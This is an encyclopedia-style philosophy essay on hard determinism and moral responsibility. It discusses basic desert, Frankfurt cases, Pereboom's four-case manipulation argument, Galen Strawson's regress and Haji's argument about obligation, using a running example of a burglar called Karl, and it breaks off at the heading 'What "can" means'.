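# Hard determinism and moral responsibility: blame, desert and the design of social arrangements

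## What hard determinism says and what it denies

Hard determinism is the position in the philosophy of free will that causal determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility. Causal determinism is the claim that the past together with the laws of nature fixes every later event, including human choices. Hard determinists conclude that nobody deserves blame for acting badly or praise for acting well. The position has a long history but few defenders today, though a wider family of views called responsibility skepticism also denies desert. Responsibility skeptics disagree with their critics, and sometimes with each other, about how much of ordinary morality depends on desert.

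A man called Karl learns that an elderly neighbour keeps her savings at home, thinks about it for a week, and breaks in at night. She wakes, he pushes her out of the way, and she breaks a hip. Nobody forced him, he was neither drunk nor deluded, and he knew it was wrong. People who hear the story will say that Karl caused the injury, acted wrongly, is dangerous, should answer for what he did, and deserves to suffer for it. A hard determinist must reject the last claim. The others need a closer look, because people use the word "responsible" for nearly all of them.

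### What a hard determinist can still say of Karl

The easiest claim for a hard determinist to keep is that Karl caused the broken hip. This is causal responsibility, which has little to do with morality. In *Moral Responsibility Reconsidered* (2022), Gregg Caruso and Derk Pereboom point out that a hurricane can be responsible in this sense for destroying a city, and a sick infant for ruining a shirt. They add that skeptics can also keep civil liability, the legal duty to pay for damage. Karl's neighbour has a right to compensation, and a court can make him pay her hospital bill without assuming that he deserves to be worse off.

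"Karl acted wrongly" is a judgment about the burglary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism About Moral Responsibility* (2018), optimistic skeptics, who think that life without desert would go well enough, hold that their skepticism leaves such judgments unaffected. Some philosophers doubt this because they think an act can be wrong only if the agent could have avoided it. Hard determinism poses less of a threat to the claim that Karl is dangerous, which is a prediction of the kind people also make about icy roads.

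The burglary is also evidence of what Karl is like. Philosophers call an action attributable to a person when it reflects his character or values. Karl planned for a week and put money ahead of an old woman's safety. If a hypnotist had steered him through the same movements, we could conclude little about him. Caruso and Pereboom think a skeptic can fully accept attributability. They illustrate this with praise for Albert Einstein, who told an interviewer in 1929 that he claimed credit for nothing because forces beyond anyone's control determine everything. One can agree with him and still call him an exceptionally original thinker, and one can likewise call Karl callous.

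Karl can weigh reasons, so his neighbour can reasonably ask him why he did it and whether he thought it was right. Being open to such questions is called answerability. If his reasons are bad, she can dispute them, demand an apology or ask him to change. Pereboom defends such exchanges because they can protect people, repair relationships and improve the wrongdoer's character. As *Free Will Skeptics Can Have Their Basic Desert and Eat It Too* (2022) summarises his view, answerability requires only that a person respond to reasons, which people can do without free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* lists other philosophers who use "answerability" for something much closer to attributability, so a skeptic who promises to keep it should specify which version.

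Caruso and Pereboom locate the dispute between skeptics and their opponents in accountability, understood as making people liable to harm that they deserve. The philosopher Gary Watson distinguished accountability from attributability in a reply to Susan Wolf, who had argued that tracing a bad act to someone's "real self" is a superficial kind of assessment if a terrible childhood produced that self. Watson thought such assessments go deep, but he agreed that holding people responsible involves something more. We make demands on one another and respond adversely when someone fails to meet them, whether with an angry word, public shaming or prison. Because these responses hurt, we have to ask whether they are fair, a question that does not arise when we merely describe someone's character.

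Attributionists such as T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith deny that there is any such gap. On their view, Karl is accountable for the burglary if it reflects his own judgments about what matters, however he came to make them. This would be awkward for a hard determinist who hoped to keep attributability and drop the rest. But critics complain that blame, as attributionists describe it, is little more than a negative judgment of the person. If so, a hard determinist can make that judgment of Karl too. If attributionist blame also includes the claim that Karl ought to suffer, attributionists still have to show why a fact about his character would justify that claim.

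### Basic desert

Pereboom gave the disputed notion of moral responsibility its standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on skepticism quotes. A person is morally responsible for an action in this sense if it is his in such a way that he would deserve blame if he understood that it was wrong, and praise if he understood that it was morally exemplary. The desert is basic when he deserves the response "just because" he performed the action with that understanding, and not because of the response's good effects or rules that people might have agreed on. Basic desert is a technical term, but the philosopher Menges finds the idea in ordinary life. We think that neighbours who help us move house deserve praise and that those who keep us awake all night deserve blame, and we think so because of what they did, what they knew and what control they had.

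Caruso and Stephen Morris proposed isolating the idea of basic desert by imagining an all-knowing judge who deals with people after death, when reward and punishment can do no further good. Suppose Karl and a man who never robbed anybody both come before this judge. Anyone who thinks the judge should treat Karl even slightly worse believes in basic desert. A hard determinist thinks the judge has no reason to treat him worse.

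Hard determinism, as defined here, is compatible with one kind of desert. Daniel Dennett and Manuel Vargas defend versions of a two-level view, on which a court may say that Karl deserves his sentence because the practice of talking and acting this way has good results. A footballer deserves a red card in a similar sense. The referee considers only the foul, while the people who wrote the rules had the good of the game in mind. Caruso and Pereboom reject this arrangement and would rather justify responses to wrongdoing directly by their aims. But people who hold the two-level view are not asserting the kind of desert that hard determinists deny.

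### Determinism and its rivals

If causal determinism is true, the complete state of the world a century before Karl's birth, together with the laws of nature, allowed only one future, and that future included the burglary. It does not follow that anyone could have predicted the burglary, or that Karl's decision made no difference. Had he decided to stay at home, the burglary would not have happened. This distinguishes determinism from fatalism, the idea that some things will happen whatever anyone chooses.

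Hard determinists have sometimes written as if people's choices had no effect on what happens. Baron d'Holbach, the eighteenth-century French materialist, compared a man who thinks himself free to a fly that sits on a carriage pole and congratulates itself on steering. Paul Edwards quotes the passage in "Hard and Soft Determinism", an essay in the collection *Determinism and Freedom* (1958), and treats such remarks as lapses. On his reading, no hard determinist really denied that desires, efforts and choices affect what happens.

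The main positions differ in how they answer three questions.

| Position | Is determinism true? | Could people deserve blame if it were? | Does anyone in fact deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard determinism | Yes | No | No |
| Compatibilism | Either answer is open | Yes | Usually yes |
| Libertarianism | No | No | Yes |
| Responsibility skepticism | Either answer is open | No | No |

In this debate, libertarianism is the view that people have free will, the control over action that responsibility requires, and that they could not have it in a determined world. It is unrelated to the political movement. Compatibilists think people could have free will in a determined world. George Sher, who counts himself among them, says that responsibility and causation can coexist. Hard determinism is the form of responsibility skepticism that rests on determinism.

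A compatibilist and a hard determinist may agree on every fact about Karl, including that he acted on his own desires, without compulsion, and that those desires trace back to genes and surroundings he did not choose. According to Edwards, they disagree about what follows from these facts. Edwards thought that people use two notions of responsibility, and that the same person often uses both at different times. The first requires only that the agent acted on his own unimpeded, rational desire, which is compatible with determinism. The second also requires that the agent originally chose his own character, which determinism rules out.

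Edwards's definition makes his position a little too easy to defend. If responsibility by definition requires a self-chosen character, hardly anyone will claim to have it, and a compatibilist can reply that responsibility never required so much. Pereboom's definition is better for this debate because it specifies what responsibility would justify, namely deserved blame, and leaves open what it takes to be responsible, so the two sides can disagree about the same kind of responsibility.

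### The name, and why few people now use it

The American philosopher William James, who was not a determinist, coined the term "hard determinism" in "The Dilemma of Determinism" (1884). He used it for old-fashioned determinists, who readily used words such as "fatality" and "necessitation". "Soft" determinists, who would now be called compatibilists, said that freedom was only necessity properly understood, which James called "a quagmire of evasion". He distinguished the two groups more by how bluntly they talked than by whether they thought anyone deserves blame. The definition of hard determinism in terms of moral responsibility came later.

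James illustrated hard determinism only with a quotation from Omar Khayyám. Edwards listed Holbach, Joseph Priestley, Robert Owen and Arthur Schopenhauer as hard determinists, along with the trial lawyer Clarence Darrow, who came after James's essay. Later writers usually start with Baruch Spinoza, who held in the seventeenth century that people think they are free because they are aware of their actions but not of the causes. Edwards himself defended hard determinism at a time when, he said, hardly anybody had a good word for it.

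Skeptics about desert are easier to find now, but most of them do not call themselves hard determinists. In *More Work for Hard Incompatibilism*, Tamler Sommers (2009) could name only Ted Honderich as a possible exception among contemporary skeptics; the others denied desert whether or not determinism is true. One reason is that many people take the standard interpretation of quantum mechanics to undermine universal determinism, although physicists have not refuted determinism and deterministic interpretations exist. Honderich answered that even if particles behave by chance, determinism would still hold where it matters, in brains and ordinary choices.

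The other reason is that most skeptics think desert does not depend on whether physics is deterministic. Suppose a random event in Karl's brain tipped him towards the burglary at the last moment. It is hard to see how that would make him more deserving of punishment. Pereboom calls his own position hard incompatibilism. He holds that people lack the free will that basic desert requires if determinism is true, and very probably lack it if determinism is false.

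### Looking back and looking forward

Suppose a court sends Karl to prison for three years. The judge might defend the sentence by saying that it will keep him away from other people's houses, discourage other burglars and perhaps reform him. These reasons are forward-looking, since they concern the sentence's likely effects. Or the judge might say that Karl did a serious wrong and deserves prison for it. That reason is backward-looking, and it would stand even if prison had no good effect on anyone. A hard determinist cannot accept retributivism, the view that the state should punish wrongdoers because they deserve it.

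Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act, rule or institution depends on how good its consequences are. Its best-known form is utilitarianism, which measures consequences by people's welfare. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* describes two approaches to everyday praise and blame. On a broadly Kantian approach, we praise and blame people because they freely chose what they did, while on a utilitarian approach we do so because it benefits society.

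A forward-looking view need not be consequentialist. Pereboom appeals to the right of threatened people to protect themselves, which does not depend on calculating the greatest total good. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point in another essay in *Determinism and Freedom*, about proposals to treat crime as a disease and cure people before they offend. He thought that supporters and opponents of these proposals both assumed retribution was the only alternative. Hart instead proposed a system that aims at deterrence but punishes only people who have broken a law and have no excuse, so that citizens can foresee what the law will do to them and control it by their choices. He did not think this argument could defend moral responsibility against a determinist, but it does show that someone can give up retribution and still limit what the state may do to people.

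### Two questions

Anyone who gives up basic desert has to work out which other moral concepts must change with it. Resentment, guilt, forgiveness and obligation may each contain a claim about desert, or may only be associated with one. Sommers adds that the answer matters because the case against desert rests on intuitions about fairness, so if its consequences are unbelievable, that counts against its premises.

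Blame is the hardest case. According to *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, most philosophers assume that blame has a characteristic sting and that this harm needs a justification. Milder notions include the "dispraise" of J. J. C. Smart, a mid-century utilitarian, which is supposed to grade conduct without hurting anyone. Perhaps some response to Karl could serve the purpose of blame, getting him to see what he did and to behave differently, without any claim that he deserves it. Such a response could be called pseudo-blame, though the term is not established in the literature. Dispraise may be too mild to change Karl, or anything strong enough to change him may need desert to justify it.

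Determinism, a thesis about how events follow from one another, neither implies nor follows from consequentialism, a thesis about what makes actions right. People have long hoped that determinism could support planning by consequences. If debts, bad company and a violent home made Karl a burglar, a society that understands this could arrange things so that fewer people become burglars. But a hard determinist can consistently hold that Karl has rights that no social benefit overrides.

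Planners do not need universal determinism either. They need reliable tendencies, and a world with some chance in it can have plenty of those. They also need detailed knowledge, because a planner who knows only that Karl's burglary had causes does not yet know which of them to change.

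## Does determinism remove desert?

A compatibilist can agree that the past and the laws of nature fixed Karl's burglary before he was born and still think he deserves blame for it. Hard determinists therefore need a further premise that connects determinism with desert. So do libertarians, who also hold that nobody could deserve blame in a determined world. Philosophers call both groups incompatibilists. The most familiar candidate for the premise is that Karl could not have done anything else.

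### The ability to do otherwise

1. A person deserves blame for an act only if he could have done otherwise.
2. If determinism is true, nobody could ever have done otherwise.
3. Therefore, if determinism is true, nobody deserves blame.

Philosophers usually support the second premise with the consequence argument, which Carl Ginet, Peter van Inwagen and David Wiggins developed separately in the 1960s and 1970s. On this argument, Karl could have stayed at home only if he could have altered the past or the laws of nature that together fixed the burglary, and nobody can do either.

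Older compatibilists replied that "Karl could have stayed at home" means only that he would have stayed at home if he had chosen to. That can be true in a determined world. But Michael McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the Manipulation Argument*, recalls a counterexample that persuades even compatibilists like him. A woman with a phobia of red sweets would touch one if she chose to, but the phobia stops her from choosing to, so she cannot touch one. Some compatibilists still attack the second premise. David Lewis, for example, agreed that nobody can break a law of nature, but thought that Karl was able to stay at home, and that if he had, the laws would have been slightly different.

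In 1969 Harry Frankfurt attacked the first premise instead. In his example, Jones shoots Smith for reasons of his own. Unknown to Jones, a man called Black also wants Smith dead, and will take control of Jones if Jones is about to back out. Jones never wavers, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have avoided shooting Smith, but that seems a poor excuse, because Black's presence made no difference to what Jones did or why.

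Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet objected that Black needs some sign of what Jones is about to do. If the sign guarantees the shooting, the example assumes determinism, and an incompatibilist has no reason to agree that Jones deserves blame. If it doesn't, Jones could still have chosen not to shoot after the sign appeared.

Pereboom is a skeptic about desert, but he sides with Frankfurt here and has built an example to avoid the objection. Caruso (2014) describes it in a précis of Pereboom's *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*. Joe is tempted to claim an illegal tax deduction. He can decide against it only if he first pays more attention to the moral reasons, which he can do at will, and even then he might cheat. A neuroscientist has secretly fitted him with a device that will make him choose to cheat if his attention reaches that level. It never does, and Joe cheats on his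 own. Nothing determined his choice, because at each moment he could still have become more attentive at the next.

Joe could have escaped blame for cheating by attending to the moral reasons, because the device would then have taken over. But he didn't know this, so having that way out can hardly explain why he is to blame. Pereboom concludes that desert depends on where an act came from rather than on whether the agent had alternatives.

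A hard determinist who accepts this conclusion can no longer argue that Karl does not deserve blame because he could not have done otherwise. His lack of alternatives may still matter to whether he had a duty to stay at home, if "ought" implies "can". But the question about desert becomes whether an act can be Karl's own, in the way that desert requires, when its causes began before his birth.

### What compatibilists think is enough

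Compatibilists have proposed several conditions for an act to be someone's own. Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their desires. An unwilling drug addict wants the drug but also wants not to act on this craving. Karl has no such conflict. He wanted the money, and he was content to act on that desire. Gary Watson thought that a desire about a desire was just one more desire, and not for that reason more the person's own. He asked instead whether people act on what they value. Philosophers call both proposals accounts of identification, because they pick out the motives a person identifies with.

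John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza look at how the agent reached his decision. If Karl had seen a police car outside the house, he would have gone home. His deliberation was reasons-responsive, meaning that it would have led to a different decision if he had had strong enough reasons, and would have done so in a reasonably sane and stable pattern. A kleptomaniac might have gone in even with the police watching. R. Jay Wallace adds that a responsible person must have a general ability to understand moral reasons and to govern his conduct by them. None of these conditions requires Karl to have been able to do otherwise in the exact circumstances. They also match many of the excuses people already accept, such as compulsion and severe mental illness.

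A skeptic can grant that Karl meets all these conditions. The conditions describe how the burglary came from Karl, but not how he became a man who would commit it. The skeptic then has to show that how he became that man affects what he deserves.

### The transfer of non-responsibility

Sommers sets out the case against desert as follows.

1. Some form of scientific naturalism is true, whether deterministic or not.
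2. If so, everything people do results from processes that trace back to factors beyond their control.
3. If an act results from such processes, the agent does not deserve blame or praise for it.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame or praise.

Scientific naturalism is, roughly, the view that human beings are wholly part of the natural world that science describes. A hard determinist would replace it with determinism in the argument. Some libertarians reject the second premise because they think undetermined events in the brain give people the control they need. Compatibilists usually reject the third, which philosophers call the transfer of non-responsibility principle.

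As Sommers words it, the third premise comes close to asserting the conclusion. Fischer and Ravizza, who do not accept the principle, stated it more carefully. In their version, if nobody is even partly responsible for one fact, and nobody is even partly responsible for its leading to a second, then nobody is even partly responsible for the second. In van Inwagen's example, a cobra bites a man called John. If nobody is responsible for the bite, and nobody is responsible for the fact that such a bite would kill him, then nobody is responsible for his death. By the same reasoning, if nobody is responsible for the state of the world a century before Karl's birth, and nobody is responsible for its leading to the burglary, then nobody is responsible for the burglary, including Karl.

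Ravizza found cases in which the principle fails. A saboteur sets off explosives on a glacier, and the avalanche destroys an enemy camp. Unknown to her, the ice was already eroding, and a natural avalanche would have destroyed the camp at the same moment. Nobody is responsible for the erosion, or for the fact that it made the camp's destruction certain, but the saboteur is surely responsible for destroying the camp. The skeptic can reply by limiting the principle to cases with a single chain of causes. The explosives and the erosion are separate routes to the same result, whereas in a determined world the distant past produces the burglary only through Karl's own deliberation.

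McKenna's objection is harder to answer. The cobra's victim does not decide anything, so we learn little from his death about cases in which prior causes work through someone's reasoning. An incompatibilist needs a case in which a person deliberates normally, prior causes make his decision inevitable, and we agree that he is not responsible. Compatibilists will not agree to this about an ordinary decision in a determined world, and McKenna thinks only manipulation cases could work.

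### The four cases of Professor Plum

Richard Taylor had already used a manipulation case in 1963. He imagined a physiologist who presses buttons to produce acts of will in another man, making him squeeze a trigger and kill a passer-by. Taylor called the man a puppet. Contemporary compatibilists can agree, because the man has none of the capacities they require for moral responsibility, but Pereboom's cases are much harder for them to dismiss.

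In every case, Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for his own advantage, and kills her. He often reasons selfishly, but he sometimes acts for moral reasons when his selfish reasons are weak. He isn't driven by an irresistible urge. He wants to be moved by the desire he acts on, and he would have decided differently had he expected worse consequences for himself. He therefore meets the conditions for moral responsibility set by Frankfurt, by Fischer and Ravizza, and by Wallace. The cases differ only in the history of his decision. These are the 2014 versions of the cases, as Caruso reports them.

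**Case 1.** Just before Plum starts to think about White, a team of neuroscientists presses a button that puts his brain into a strongly egoistic state. They know his reasoning will then lead him to kill her. Without their intervention, he would not kill her.

In Case 2, the neuroscientists intervene only once, at the beginning of Plum's life. They program him to reason selfishly often enough that, decades later, his circumstances determine him to kill White. The intervention shapes his whole character rather than one episode of thought. Pereboom argues that the delay cannot matter, since it would be arbitrary to excuse Plum if the scientists acted seconds before the killing but blame him if they acted forty years before it.

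**Case 3.** No neuroscientists are involved. Plum's community trains him to have the same habits of reasoning, and the training ends before he is old enough to resist or change it. This cause is familiar, but other people still shaped him in a way he could not control.

In Case 4, Plum has a normal upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything. Nobody set out to make him selfish. His reasoning, and the brain processes that carry it out, are the same as in the earlier cases.

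The argument is then short.

1. In Case 1, Plum does not deserve blame, although he meets the compatibilist conditions.
2. No difference between one case and the next bears on whether he deserves blame.
3. Therefore Plum does not deserve blame in Case 4.
4. Plum in Case 4 is like any other wrongdoer in a determined world.
5. Therefore, if determinism is true, no wrongdoer deserves blame.

Pereboom adds that the best explanation of our verdict on all four cases is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision. A critic could object that the verdict is instead explained by the neuroscientists' intentions, which are missing from Case 4. Pereboom responds by replacing the neuroscientists with a machine that formed by chance. Plum seems no more blameworthy if the machine produces the same state in his brain.

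### Looking for a difference between the cases

A compatibilist who agrees that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 must find a relevant difference between that case and Case 4. McKenna calls this a soft-line reply. Pereboom notes in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that it commits its defenders to a plausible condition on responsibility that Plum fails to meet in some of the cases. Fischer, who at first gave a soft-line reply, also requires that a person's way of deciding be his own. Pereboom answered that Plum owns his reasoning in Case 1 about as much as in Case 2.

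Many soft-line replies concentrate on Case 1. In Pereboom's 2001 version, the neuroscientists controlled Plum moment by moment, and critics objected that this bypassed his agency altogether. Kristin Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, concluded that the manipulation argument was untenable and that compatibilism remained tenable. Pereboom then reduced the intervention to a single push of a button, but *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) renews the objection. It argues that Plum in Case 1 does not even act intentionally, which would mean that his innocence does not depend on determinism.

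David Shoemaker, in a review of *Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, asks what Plum was like before anyone pressed the button. If Plum was selfish but gentle, and never saw any point in hurting people, the killing is out of character and we may well excuse him. But the other three cases don't involve a gentler Plum whose reasoning the scientists have displaced. If Plum had instead talked for years about hating White, the button resembles an ordinary nudge, and Shoemaker suspects that most of us would blame him.

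Pereboom defends the new Case 1 by arguing that outside influences often make people more selfish, as when someone hears that the home team has lost, and nobody thinks this destroys their agency. The comparison helps to show that Plum is still an agent, but it also makes the case less persuasive as a starting point, because we still blame people who act selfishly after their team loses. Pereboom could start instead from Case 2, where Plum has had the same character all his life. Critics who rely on the oddity of the button would then need a new objection.

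McKenna doubts that soft-line replies can succeed for long. Each time a compatibilist identifies a missing condition, the incompatibilist can rewrite the story so that the manipulators supply it. The compatibilist could stop this only by showing that nobody could artificially reproduce the causes of a free act, and McKenna sees no good reason to believe that.

### Accepting that manipulated Plum may be responsible

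McKenna's own reply takes the hard line. He grants that nothing relevant changes between the cases but denies that Plum is clearly blameless in Case 1. He works backwards from Case 4, where Plum is as complicated as anyone we know, can feel remorse, pride, gratitude and resentment, and had a normal moral education. Someone undecided about determinism should say it is unclear whether Plum deserves blame in Case 4. If the cases really are alike, she should say the same about Cases 3, 2 and 1. McKenna needs only enough doubt to block Pereboom's first premise, not proof that Plum deserves blame in Case 1.

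Pereboom replied that people can be undecided in two ways. A confirmed agnostic thinks that no further consideration could settle the question, and she will be just as undecided about Case 1. A neutral inquirer is still looking for considerations that might settle it. For her, Case 1 is new evidence, just as a clear example often helps people judge an unclear one.

McKenna accepts that the argument should address the neutral inquirer, and that Cases 1 and 2 should move her some way towards incompatibilism. He denies that they should fully persuade her, because other cases count against it. In one, a child called Ann saw a parent die slowly while undergoing chemotherapy, at a time when the treatment was brutal. She came to believe that life should not be squandered, and has lived accordingly. She did not choose what shaped her, but she regards it as a source of her freedom, and most people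 would hold her responsible for how she lives. Nomy Arpaly has collected similar examples, including religious conversion and the birth of a child, which can change someone's values without their choosing it.

Pereboom concedes that our reaction to Ann counts against his view, though he thinks we can celebrate what she has made of her life without saying that she deserves praise. He could add that Ann's story leaves open whether her childhood determined everything she later did, and most readers will assume that she had some say. Plum's story rules out that assumption. Our reaction to Ann therefore shows that people readily accept formative influences, but not that they accept complete determination by them.

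The hard-line reply also relies on the perspective of the person who acts. D. Moore argues that McKenna and Sofia Jeppsson, another defender of the reply, give this perspective too much weight. If Spinoza was right that ignorance of causes makes people feel free, there is reason to share Moore's suspicion, because that perspective is bound to favour freedom. Andrew Latham and Hannah Tierney have objected to manipulation arguments for a different reason, which is that manipulators control one person while determinism applies to everyone.

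So the four cases give some reason to doubt compatibilism, but they don't refute it. A reader who is certain that Plum is blameless in Case 1, and can find no difference between the cases, should accept that determinism rules out desert. But McKenna has shown that one can reasonably be uncertain whether Plum is blameless in Case 1.

### Galen Strawson's regress

Pereboom's four cases all stipulate determinism. The philosopher Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, offers an argument that does without it. Strawson (1994), in *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, gives several versions, which come to this:

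1. When people act for reasons, they do what they do because of the way they are, mentally speaking.
2. To be truly responsible for what they do, they must therefore be truly responsible for the way they are, at least in crucial mental respects.
3. To be truly responsible for that, they must have chosen to be that way.
4. They could make such a choice only in the light of preferences and values that they already had.
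5. To be truly responsible for the choice, they must have chosen those earlier preferences and values too, and so on without end.
6. Nobody can complete an infinite series of choices, so nobody is truly responsible for anything.

Strawson grants that people can change themselves. Karl could resolve to become a better man, and might succeed. But his wish to change and his strength of will would come from the person he already is, and ultimately from heredity and early experience.

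Chance would not make Karl responsible, since he is no more responsible for random events than for his genes. Strawson raises the same objection to Kane, a libertarian who thinks people form their characters through partly undetermined efforts of will. Strawson asks why a person whose effort turns out well is not merely lucky.

Pereboom reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Imagine Karl at the door with his motives so evenly balanced that everything about him up to that moment makes the burglary 50 per cent likely. If prior events are the only causes, nothing about Karl settles whether he goes in. Some libertarians respond that Karl himself, rather than any event in him, causes the decision. Pereboom thinks this would give people enough control but fits badly with physics. Suppose physical laws give a certain type of bodily movement a probability of 0.32. To match that probability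 over many cases, free agents would have to choose the movement about 32 per cent of the time, and it would be a wild coincidence if they did.

Strawson's second step is open to doubt. Compatibilists deny that a person must have made himself to be responsible for what he does. They think he need only have acted free of certain constraints, such as compulsions and threats. Strawson replies that this gives us a kind of responsibility, but not true responsibility, which he explains using the story of heaven and hell. People have true responsibility if it at least makes sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of them. Strawson reports that his argument convinced all but two of his students in fifteen years.

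Deserving heaven or hell is a very high standard, and someone could think that Karl deserves an angry word without thinking that anybody could deserve damnation. Strawson would deny that Karl deserves even the angry word. On his view, punishing people for their actions is ultimately as unjust as punishing them for the colour of their hair. A compatibilist will answer that Karl's decisions respond to reasons and hair colour does not. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether responding to reasons is enough for desert.

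McKenna objects to using the self-creation requirement as a premise. It may be true, he says, but it merely expresses the incompatibilist's intuition, so it cannot support incompatibilism. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Robert Hartman adds that some of our ordinary ideas about luck and responsibility support the requirement and others contradict it, so Strawson cannot simply appeal to common sense.

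### What compatibilists are defending

Not all compatibilists defend the kind of desert that skeptics deny. In *Compatibilism and Moral Claimancy*, Seth Shabo distinguishes three conceptions of responsibility. On the robust conception, wrongdoers deserve blame in the basic sense. On the intermediate one, they are fair targets of blame whether or not they deserve it in that sense. On the weakest, which the philosopher Moritz Schlick held, they are appropriate targets whenever blaming them is useful. Robust desert can mean either that it would be wrong to let the wrongdoer off or only that he has lost his protection against blame. Shabo thinks the second, weaker sense would be enough to vindicate compatibilism.

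McKenna defends a robust conception of desert. He compares blame to a move in a conversation. Karl's burglary expresses how little his neighbour's safety matters to him, and she answers with resentment. Karl can then offer an excuse, a justification or an apology, and she may forgive him. On this account, Karl deserves other people's open resentment and indignation. This will hurt him, because he will lose their good will and, if he takes them seriously, feel guilty.

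In *Basically Deserved Blame and Its Value*, McKenna argues that this kind of harm can be good in itself, not only for what it achieves. If Karl feels guilty about the broken hip, he suffers because he has begun to care about the woman he injured. Grief also hurts because we care about someone, and few of us would want a widow to feel nothing, even though her grief cannot bring anyone back. This reasoning does not obviously justify three years in prison, so it falls well short of retributivism.

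A skeptic can accept much of this. Pereboom thinks that a wrongdoer who rejects basic desert can still feel deep sorrow at what he did and resolve to change. If that sorrow has the same value as guilt, its value comes from Karl's concern for his neighbour, and desert adds nothing. McKenna could answer that Karl's pain is good partly because he himself did the wrong, unlike a horrified bystander. Even so, McKenna's account only explains what a wrongdoer would deserve and why it would be good for him to get it. To show that someone whose whole character has causes outside his control can deserve it, McKenna still needs his reply to the manipulation argument.

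Shabo doubts that the robust conception can be saved, and offers his own manipulation case. Natasha, a politician, has a chance to ruin a rival by leaking to a journalist. She would have resisted if left alone, but neuroscientists press an "Ego Button" that fills her mind with the question of what would best serve her interests, and she leaks. Some compatibilists reply that she kept her general ability to act on moral reasons, just as a pianist can still play the piano when there is none in reach. On their view, it is unfair to blame people who lack the ability, but not people who merely lack an opportunity to use it. Shabo's incompatibilist agrees that lacking the ability excuses people, but sees no reason to think it is the only excuse.

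Shabo therefore retreats to the intermediate conception. He argues that a person who does not deserve blame cannot always complain that blaming him is unfair, because the moral community may reject a cynical demand for exemption. This would preserve resentment and indignation, but a hard determinist who denies only basic desert could object only by adding that it is always unfair to blame people who do not deserve it.

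### The premises still in dispute

Pereboom and McKenna both reject the premise that desert requires the ability to do otherwise, which other incompatibilists and some compatibilists still accept. They also agree that Plum can meet the compatibilist conditions in every case, and that nothing relevant changes between the first case and the last. They disagree about whether Plum's blamelessness in Case 1 is clear enough to settle what we should say about Case 4. Soft-line compatibilists accept that he is blameless in Case 1 but deny that the cases are relevantly alike. Sommers and his compatibilist opponents disagree about whether someone can deserve blame for an act whose causes all trace back to factors beyond their control. Galen Strawson and his critics disagree about whether people must be responsible for their characters to be responsible for their acts.

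Sommers believes the skeptics will win, but he thinks they must still weigh the transfer principle against the equally intuitive belief that people sometimes deserve blame. He suggests asking which of the two is harder to give up, which fits better with our other well-founded beliefs, which we could explain away as a product of evolution or culture, and which is more useful to hold. Several of these questions depend on what else we would have to give up if we gave up desert, beginning with the idea that Karl ought not to have broken in.

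## Obligation, deliberation and planning in a determined world

Most people would say that Karl ought not to have broken in. A hard determinist may want to agree, since this doesn't imply anything about what Karl deserves. Planners rely on claims of the same kind. A council that pays for a school programme to keep boys from becoming burglars assumes that burglary is wrong, that it ought to prevent burglaries where it can, and that some ways of preventing them are impermissible. The philosopher Ishtiyaque Haji has argued since the 1990s that determinism threatens all these claims. If he is right, a hard determinist has to give up much more than desert.

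### Haji's argument

Haji (2021), in *Obligation Incompatibilism and Blameworthiness*, starts from two principles, which are the first two premises here.

1. A person ought to do something only if he can do it, and ought to refrain from something only if he can refrain from it.
2. An act is wrong for a person if and only if he ought to refrain from it.
3. Therefore an act is wrong for a person only if he can refrain from it.
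4. If determinism is true, nobody can refrain from anything that he in fact does.
5. Therefore, if determinism is true, nothing that anybody does is wrong.

It does not follow that the burglary was permissible. Haji thinks an act can be permissible only if the agent has the same kind of control, so he would call the burglary "amoral".

Haji once thought that people in a determined world could still deserve blame, because blame depends on what the agent believes. Trakakis (2007), in *Whither Morality in a Hard Determinist World?*, retells his example of Dr Deadly, who injects a patient with a drug to kill him but cures him instead. She did what she ought to have done, yet she seems blameworthy. Haji now adds that people who understood determinism and its implications would never believe they were acting wrongly, so they could not be blameworthy. Hard determinists will welcome this conclusion,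 but the same reasoning counts against their alternatives to retribution, because anyone who wants to deter offenders, or to detain them as we quarantine carriers of a disease, must say that this is permissible and that harsher treatment would not be.

Haji goes further and concludes that nobody in a determined world has any obligations, even ones they fulfil. His two principles do not support this. Suppose Karl's sister also hears about the savings and stays at home. She could not have done anything else, but she could stay at home, because she did. The first principle therefore allows that she ought to have stayed at home, and if she ought to have, the second makes breaking in wrong for her. Haji reasons that nothing can be wrong for anyone if people cannot avoid what they do, but he overlooks the acts that people do not commit.

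Elzein (2020) points out in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* that Haji needs a further principle to reach the stronger conclusion, namely that people ought to do something only if they are also able not to do it. Elzein finds this implausible. She could not bring herself to saw off a healthy child's arms for any amount of money, yet she is surely still obliged not to. We accept that "ought" implies "can" because it is unreasonable to demand the impossible, but it is not unreasonable to demand that people do what they cannot avoid doing.

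Haji defends the further principle using the philosopher Fred Feldman's theory that people ought to bring about the best world they can. The sun will rise tomorrow in every world we can bring about, so without the further principle the theory would give us all a duty to make it rise. Elzein's simpler solution is to limit duties to outcomes that depend on our intentions, which excludes the sunrise but not the child's safety.

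If Elzein is right, people in a determined world have only the duties they fulfil. This is odd, because it seems to let people escape a duty by ignoring it. Elzein imagines Ada, whose rich uncle collapses on the day he plans to cut most of her inheritance. If Ada walks away, she had no duty to call an ambulance. Elzein replies that the duty was never Ada's basic reason to call one. Her reason was that her uncle might die and leave two small children destitute, and that reason is just as strong if the duty depends on her choice. This is a good answer to the question of what Ada should think beforehand, but if she walks away, the children still cannot say that she did wrong.

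### What "can" means

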